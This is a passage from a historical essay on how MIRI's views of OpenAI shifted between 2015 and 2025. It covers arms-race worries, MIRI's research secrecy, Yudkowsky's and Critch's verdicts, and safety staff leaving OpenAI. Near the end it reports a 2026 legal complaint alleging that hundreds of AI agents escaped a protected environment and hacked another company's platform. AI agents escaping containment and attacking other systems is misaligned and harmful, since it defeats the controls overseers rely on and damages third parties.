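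Bensinger then listed five ways in which OpenAI's existence had changed MIRI's plans. OpenAI was in a better position to convince skeptics that long-run AI risk is a serious matter, so MIRI was more confident about scaling back its own outreach. (In reply to another question he explained that outreach was shrinking only as a share of MIRI's work, to something like one hour for every six of research.)

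He next said that more leading laboratories meant more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, which he called "a serious risk". MIRI was spending more of its outreach time on encouraging the big developers to collaborate. But OpenAI was a nonprofit that said it wanted laboratories to work together, so it might be a useful mediator between them.

The fourth point was that researchers at OpenAI and Google had become more interested in safety, which made it more valuable for MIRI to build ties with the machine learning field. This was one reason MIRI started a new research program on aligning AI systems similar to those that existed at the time, and half of its research team had begun work on it (MIRI, 2016). Finally, Bensinger wrote that more money for cutting-edge AI research "shortens timelines to AGI", so MIRI was giving somewhat more attention to work that would be useful if AGI came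 soon. Jessica Taylor, who led the new program, said its designers had asked what they would study if they knew that AGI was about twenty years away and would resemble deep learning.

Two of the five points, arms races and shorter timelines, are reasons to think that OpenAI was doing harm, and Soares's welcome ten months earlier had mentioned neither. Bensinger presented them as facts to plan around, without weighing them against the advantages or saying whether the world would have been better off without OpenAI. A reader could conclude that MIRI was pleased overall, or that it was making the best of a bad situation.

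Both harms would have followed even if OpenAI had kept all its research secret, and Bensinger said nothing about its policy of publishing. Perhaps he thought the question less urgent now that OpenAI had said it would put safety first, or perhaps he agreed with Bostrom that one more open laboratory made little difference. Openness came up in the session only in connection with MIRI's own work. When a reader asked what MIRI would do if its research succeeded, Bourgon answered that someone might also learn how to build misaligned AI from designs for AI that people can align, in which case MIRI would have to be more careful with them. Two years later MIRI stopped publishing its research by default.

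## How and why did MIRI's verdict on OpenAI change?

In October 2016 Bensinger listed arms races and earlier AGI among OpenAI's effects, but he also called its people collaborators. Six years later he and Soares judged OpenAI harmful on net, mainly because it brought AGI closer. They had known about that effect all along, but in the meantime MIRI's leaders had come to believe that AGI might arrive fairly soon and that alignment research would not be ready for it.

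### The decision to stop publishing

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Several colleagues helped write the post, and Soares signed it.

MIRI was working on what Soares called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He used two pieces of mathematics to explain why publishing such work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error can be. It does not make computers faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but the people who developed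 machine learning relied on it heavily. An insight into how to aim an AI at a goal might likewise help somebody build a more powerful AI, and this might not become clear for five or ten years.

Secrecy also seemed to make the researchers more productive. Soares reported that he and others had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would get out. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. MIRI still told supporters about the policy in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which opened that year's fundraiser.

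This was a much stricter view of openness than OpenAI's leaders had reached in January 2016. Sutskever had planned to share research until OpenAI got close to building AI, whereas Soares thought even early theory might be too risky to share. By his standard, a laboratory that published working deep learning methods was presumably taking a bigger risk than MIRI ever had. But he did not draw that conclusion, and a footnote praised Paul Christiano of OpenAI as a "top-tier researcher" who was working directly on the core problems of alignment. The policy shows that MIRI had rejected openness for its own work, but it is poor evidence that MIRI had turned against OpenAI.

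MIRI may have had few results to withhold. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a staff member confirmed that MIRI had adopted the policy because it feared speeding up AI, but also wrote that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

### Yudkowsky's tweets in 2021

According to MIRI's own history, its leaders became more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they doubted that their existing research, or the field's, would produce results in time. That year OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could write passable text on almost any subject.

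In 2021, in a Twitter thread about how much respect billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a nascent spirit of cooperation. He added that the net impact of the lives of everyone involved was their contribution to this harm "plus a rounding error". On LessWrong, one reader assumed he was at least half bluffing, while another thought he meant it. His later interviews suggest that he was serious.

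A LessWrong commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky explained how the damage might have happened. Developers close to AGI will need to slow down and be careful, which is hard in a race. OpenAI had created a second leading laboratory, and two are much harder to coordinate than one. It had encouraged the belief that AI researchers ought to publish everything. It had also made public how reliably language models improve as they grow, which attracted investors and new competitors. The commenter conceded that much of this would have happened eventually, and that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

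Other readers doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose. One was skeptical that cooperation had good prospects even without OpenAI, and another had long seen AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view is Soares's account of the Puerto Rico conference, written before OpenAI existed, which describes goodwill and friendly contact with DeepMind. But agreeing at a conference that a problem is hard does not commit anyone to slowing down. Altman told Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should get to AGI first, so some of the distrust predated OpenAI and helped lead to its founding.

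One reader defended openness as a way to build trust, arguing that Russia and the United States could reduce their nuclear arsenals only because each could check what the other was doing, and that a laboratory has less reason to rush if it knows how far along its rivals are. The commenter who had listed the harms replied that leading laboratories could share this information with each other without making it public. This seems right, although rivals who have never shared anything may find it hard to start when the stakes are highest.

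If the reply is right that a race was coming anyway, OpenAI's founding did less harm, but it could still have done some by starting the race sooner. Starting it three years sooner, for example, would have given alignment researchers three fewer years to work. Nobody in the discussion had a good estimate of how much sooner the race started, and Yudkowsky's claim that the launch wrecked humanity's chances depends on the difference being large.

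### "Harmful on net"

Soares added his correction to the 2015 post that November. He gave a fuller verdict in late 2022, in an essay that Bensinger wrote largely from Soares's notes. Both men viewed OpenAI's effects as "harmful on net currently", and thought the same of DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory. Soares felt a little odd singling OpenAI out. He rated its efforts to avoid killing everyone about level with DeepMind's, perhaps a bit behind those of Anthropic, which published less, and ahead of most other big names. Part of the reason for the essay was that Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to praise something OpenAI had recently published.

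They accepted that more capable systems would teach researchers something about alignment, and that some trial and error with working AGI would be necessary. But they thought some errors would kill everyone, so researchers had to understand those in advance. Soares also expected that once AGI arrived, there would be at most a few years to prevent a catastrophe, too little time to build a science of alignment from scratch. Researchers already had plenty to study, since they understood little about the systems they had. More powerful systems would therefore teach them little that they urgently needed to know, and building those systems would use up time.

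In 2016 Bensinger treated this loss of time as one of several effects for MIRI to plan around. By 2022 he and Soares thought it outweighed everything OpenAI did well. Their change of mind makes sense if they had lost confidence in alignment research, because a few lost years matter less to someone who expects alignment to be solved with decades to spare.

Soares agreed with Yudkowsky that the original OpenAI, with its idea of "an AGI in every household", had been "a pretty negative shock" after the camaraderie of Puerto Rico. Nothing in his 2015 welcome suggested this view, but he expressed it seven years later, and it does not show that he saw the launch that way at the time. Since the founding could not be undone, he preferred to assess what OpenAI was doing now. It had recently disappointed him by showing too little interest in Christiano's research while Christiano worked there, by losing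 Dario Amodei, and by concentrating on using AI to solve alignment.

Altman then sent Soares a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", a statement of OpenAI's plans, and Soares published his comments on it in March 2023. Altman wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely shared. Soares fully endorsed sharing the benefits, but wrote that equal access to early AGI sounded like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He would accept wide access only after the most dangerous period had passed. He also approved of companies doing AGI research behind closed doors, as long as they said they were doing it.

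Soares praised several passages, including OpenAI's promise to help other developers late in the race instead of competing with them. But Altman had not engaged much with the disagreements, and Soares suspected that he had made them sound minor by mixing praise with mild criticism. He therefore restated them more bluntly, writing in one case that OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed". He made this correction within weeks, whereas in December 2015 he had given readers praise without any criticism.

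### Yudkowsky's memories of 2015

Yudkowsky told the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in February 2023 how he had reacted to OpenAI's founding. Musk had attended a conference on the danger of AI, almost certainly the one in Puerto Rico, and Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were finally going to act. Instead the conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He recalled crying late at night in 2015 and concluding that humanity would not rise above its usual behavior even at the very end.

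Yudkowsky's objection was much the same as Alexander's, that nobody knew how to control such an AI. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky thought he had then decided to put a summoning circle in every household. Even if alignment were solved, the solution might depend on careful limits built into the system, which anyone with a copy could remove.

Yudkowsky also claimed that Musk chose openness because friends had been calling him a Luddite. He offered no evidence for this, and the founders had given Levy other reasons.

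In October 2025 Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein much the same story. Big Think quotes him as saying that on the day OpenAI launched he realized "that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". By his own account, the founding greatly reduced his hopes but did not end them. He had said on Bankless that he picked himself up after 2015 and kept fighting until he ran out of options, and that his remaining hopes had gone in the years since. Big Think's writer therefore overstates his reaction in saying that for Yudkowsky the world ended that day.

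This is hard to reconcile with the friendly tone of Bensinger's answer in October 2016. But Bensinger was speaking for MIRI, and Yudkowsky may have been gloomier than his colleagues. The 2022 essay describes Soares as a little less pessimistic about OpenAI than Yudkowsky, and generally less cynical about people. Yudkowsky also explained his silence, telling Bankless that AI had only recently become alarming enough for him to say what he had been thinking "for a while" without baffling everyone.

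Nothing Yudkowsky is known to have published in 2015 or 2016 confirms his memory, but it is plausible because OpenAI's plan contradicted what he had argued for years about hard takeoffs and control, and because Soares also remembered being pessimistic. Yudkowsky's two interviews are not independent evidence, since people tend to repeat stories they have told before. The interviews make it likely that the launch dismayed him, but they cannot show that MIRI as an institution thought OpenAI was harmful in 2015.

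### MIRI's own part in the founding

Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI. In a tweet on 3 February 2023, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

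Altman was needling a critic, and did not explain what Yudkowsky had contributed to the decision. But the general claim is believable. DeepMind's founders had met Thiel, their biggest early investor, through MIRI's Singularity Summit. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, repeated a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk had been to create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI. Berger did not say the suggestion was right, but thought it had received too little attention. The Ezra Klein Show, introducing its 2025 interview, noted that many of the people Yudkowsky influenced had gone on to work for AI companies.

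If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's condemnation of everyone involved in the launch comes close to applying to Yudkowsky himself. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out soon after the 2021 tweets, arguing that on Yudkowsky's view, popularizing AI safety might have done more harm than good. Still, MIRI never recommended giving everybody AI. Yudkowsky may have helped convince the founders that AGI mattered, but they decided for themselves how to respond.

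MIRI's history concedes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It does not mention OpenAI's founding or the possibility that MIRI contributed to it.

### A former MIRI researcher disagrees

Andrew Critch (2023) judged in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had, on balance, reduced the risk of human extinction. Critch had worked at MIRI, and he gave humanity only about a 20 percent chance of surviving the next fifty years.

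His main argument was that OpenAI had released products that impressed people but had flaws that worried them, so the public could finally discuss AI in concrete terms. He also thought OpenAI's testimony to Congress had helped, and that its charter gave staff and outsiders a standard to hold it to. He warned that critics were attacking OpenAI more than other companies because it said and released more, which would teach its competitors to keep quiet.

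Critch and Yudkowsky feared somewhat different disasters. Critch put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25 percent. He thought it about twice as likely that many AIs, each obedient to its owner, would gradually take over the world economy and kill people through pollution, exhausted resources and war. Early public awareness of AI is very useful if disaster comes gradually, but if it comes suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects, awareness helps only if governments stop the most dangerous work beforehand.

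According to MIRI's history, the success of ChatGPT started a much wider discussion of extinction, which partly supports Critch. MIRI shifted much of its effort to public communication in 2023, and would have had a smaller audience without OpenAI. But Critch was too generous to OpenAI in one respect. He gave OpenAI credit for its releases, but blamed Microsoft for reckless ones and wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large models. Microsoft had got into that position largely by investing in OpenAI, so OpenAI is responsible for some of the harm he saw there.

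### Did OpenAI do the alignment research?

The research Soares had hoped for in 2015 appeared, but OpenAI struggled to keep the people who did it. Christiano worked on alignment there for years, and OpenAI trained its chatbots to follow users' intentions more reliably, though Soares thought this left much of the important work untouched. Christiano, Amodei and several other safety researchers left around the start of 2021, and Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a later alignment team, left in May 2024. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, once OpenAI's technology chief, testified that Altman had falsely told her that company lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that hundreds of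 AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If the allegations are true, OpenAI could build very capable agents but could not keep them under control, which is the imbalance MIRI's people had been complaining about.

MIRI no longer considers it very important which company is the most careful. In late 2025, it described all the leading laboratories as rushing to create superintelligence and called for an international agreement to stop them.
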